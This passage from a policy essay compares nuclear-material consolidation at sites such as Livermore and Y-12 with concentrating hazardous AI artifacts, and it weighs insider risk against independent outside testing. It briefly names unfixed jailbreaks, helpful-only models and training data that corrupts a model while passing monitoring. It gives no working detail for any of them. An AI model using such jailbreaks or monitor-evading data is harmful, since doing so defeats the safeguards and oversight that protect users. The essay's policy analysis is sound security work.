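For nuclear material, Bunn and Harrell give a reason to expect the first row. One stolen bomb would be so terrible that a site with ten weapons poses nearly the same risk of theft as a site with 1,000. They conclude that the number of sites matters more than the amount at each. Merging ten stores into one removes nine places where a theft could happen and hardly increases the harm a theft would do.

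A thief who has copied one leading model's weights probably gains much less from copying those of a second model with similar abilities. A second jailbreak can be more useful, because it may unlock another company's model. Someone at a central test site who knew an unfixed jailbreak for every leading model could do far more damage than someone who knew only one. A collection of completed answers to weapons tests is also more dangerous if the answers cover different weapons.

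People can share a building without having access to each other's files. If each of the 300 people can open only the files for one project, the average harm per failure may stay close to its old level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of separation the main principle for protecting know-how, and want fewer people to know all of it.

The worst case also matters, because keeping material at fewer sites can lower the expected loss and still leave a rare failure that nobody could recover from. Someone who mainly wants to avoid such a failure would keep the material at separate sites and accept more frequent small leaks. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single model whose theft would itself be the disaster, because every extra site that holds a copy adds another chance of theft.

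### One target

A central site is an obvious target, and its reputation may make the staff complacent. Y-12 in Tennessee, one of the sites that received material from Livermore, had long been considered among the most secure in the country. On 28 July 2012, while Livermore was finishing its removal of that material, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12 and defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium before any guard saw them. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) blames "multiple system failures on several levels", including poor responses to alarms and broken security equipment.

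Keeping the material at more sites would not have fixed Y-12's equipment, and Livermore's guards had failed a test four years earlier. Bunn and Harrell argue that thieves go wherever stealing is easiest, even if other sites hold more. Closing a weak site therefore helps even when the remaining sites have faults, while merging two strong sites gains little. For AI, the weakest holder may be a supplier, as in the Mythos Preview case, so reducing the number of contractors with access to restricted models might do more good than moving a developer's best-guarded servers.

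### One gatekeeper and one way of thinking

Whoever runs the only test centre can decide which models it examines, who examines them and what the examiners may publish. If a government runs it, officials might also use models without safeguards for their own purposes, such as hacking, or delay a result that embarrasses them. Testers already depend on whoever controls access to a model. Anthropic, for example, reportedly did not let the British government's testers test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

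A partial answer is to have someone other than the body that guards the models choose the testers. That body could remove hazardous details from the testers' findings but could not stop publication, and someone else would have to settle disputes over what counts as hazardous. This would reduce the body's power without adding another copy of any model, though more people would see the sensitive material.

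Smaller numbers also mean fewer independent attempts to find a fault. If each of five separate 20-person teams has a 50% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If a single team of the 30 best people has an 80% chance, merging the teams means missing about one more fault in every six. At the illustrative p, 70 fewer people would prevent about one insider failure every 140 years. Merging therefore looks worse than keeping the teams separate, unless p is much higher or a leak is far more harmful than a missed fault. Merging looks better if the five teams all use the same methods.

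Replication is also harder for the same reason. When a result depends on a secret model, only people with access to that model can repeat the experiment, and colleagues at the same site may repeat each other's mistakes. A partial solution is for separate teams to share secure facilities, as the weapons laboratories have done. The United States kept two laboratories that design warheads, and Livermore's scientists used guarded buildings at the other sites for work they could no longer do at Livermore. Two rival AI teams could likewise test the same model on the same servers, which would give more people access to the model but wouldn't require a second copy of the weights.

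### Who checks the developer?

Livermore also shows how self-assessment can fail. The laboratory was responsible for testing its own security, and an NNSA office on the site surveyed it every year. In September 2007 that office rated the laboratory's security performance 100% satisfactory. Seven months later, independent inspectors from the Department of Energy found weaknesses that led to 54 corrective plans. One official called both the laboratory's reviews and the site office's surveys "broken" and said they had missed even the faults that were easiest to find.

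The government's site office had the authority to test the guards but had relied on the contractor's records. Although the independent inspectors had less day-to-day contact with Livermore, they staged a mock attack themselves. Government evaluators placed inside AI companies could fail as the site office did if they read the company's test results and seldom run their own tests.

An AI developer also has a commercial interest in a favourable result, and its staff may not feel free to disagree, a worry that grew after the OpenAI dismissals. If only developers' staff could do hazardous studies, outsiders could still criticise the reasoning but would have to trust the measurements.

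This is the main conflict between consolidation and independent scrutiny, but it is easier to manage than it first appears. Livermore's inspectors ran their tests and left without keeping any plutonium. An outside AI evaluator can do much the same through a temporary account, but will remember any jailbreak that worked. Excluding all outsiders would keep those memories from leaking, but it would also exclude the people most likely to report a fault that the company would prefer to ignore.

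### What can still be consolidated

Keeping artifacts at fewer sites can still allow many researchers to work, since RAND's limits on who can copy a model's weights don't restrict how many people query it. Reducing the number of researchers would protect more, including jailbreaks and know-how, but it would also prevent far more research. That reduction makes sense only for artifacts that are both very dangerous and easy to carry away.

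| Artifact | Can developers and researchers still consolidate it? |
|---|---|
| Weights of unreleased models | Yes, by keeping them on a few guarded servers |
| Access to helpful-only models | Yes, by approving fewer accounts and closing them after each test |
| Unpublished answers to weapons tests | Mostly, if everyone who holds a copy deletes it |
| Training data that corrupts a model and passes monitoring | Mostly, on the same condition |
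| Working jailbreaks | Only until somebody posts them |
| Know-how | Hardly, except by limiting how much each person learns |
| Published weights, tests, jailbreaks and model organisms | No |

The deletion of a file is harder to verify than the removal of plutonium. Inspectors can count and weigh what leaves a vault, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a file. Once material is public, restricting who may study it only hinders people who obey the rules, so moving work on LLaMA or the WMDP questions into a guarded building would achieve nothing.

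AI developers also have much less time than Livermore had. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a five-year programme to consolidate existing models would protect mostly obsolete ones. A developer would do better to decide who can copy a new model and where before training it.
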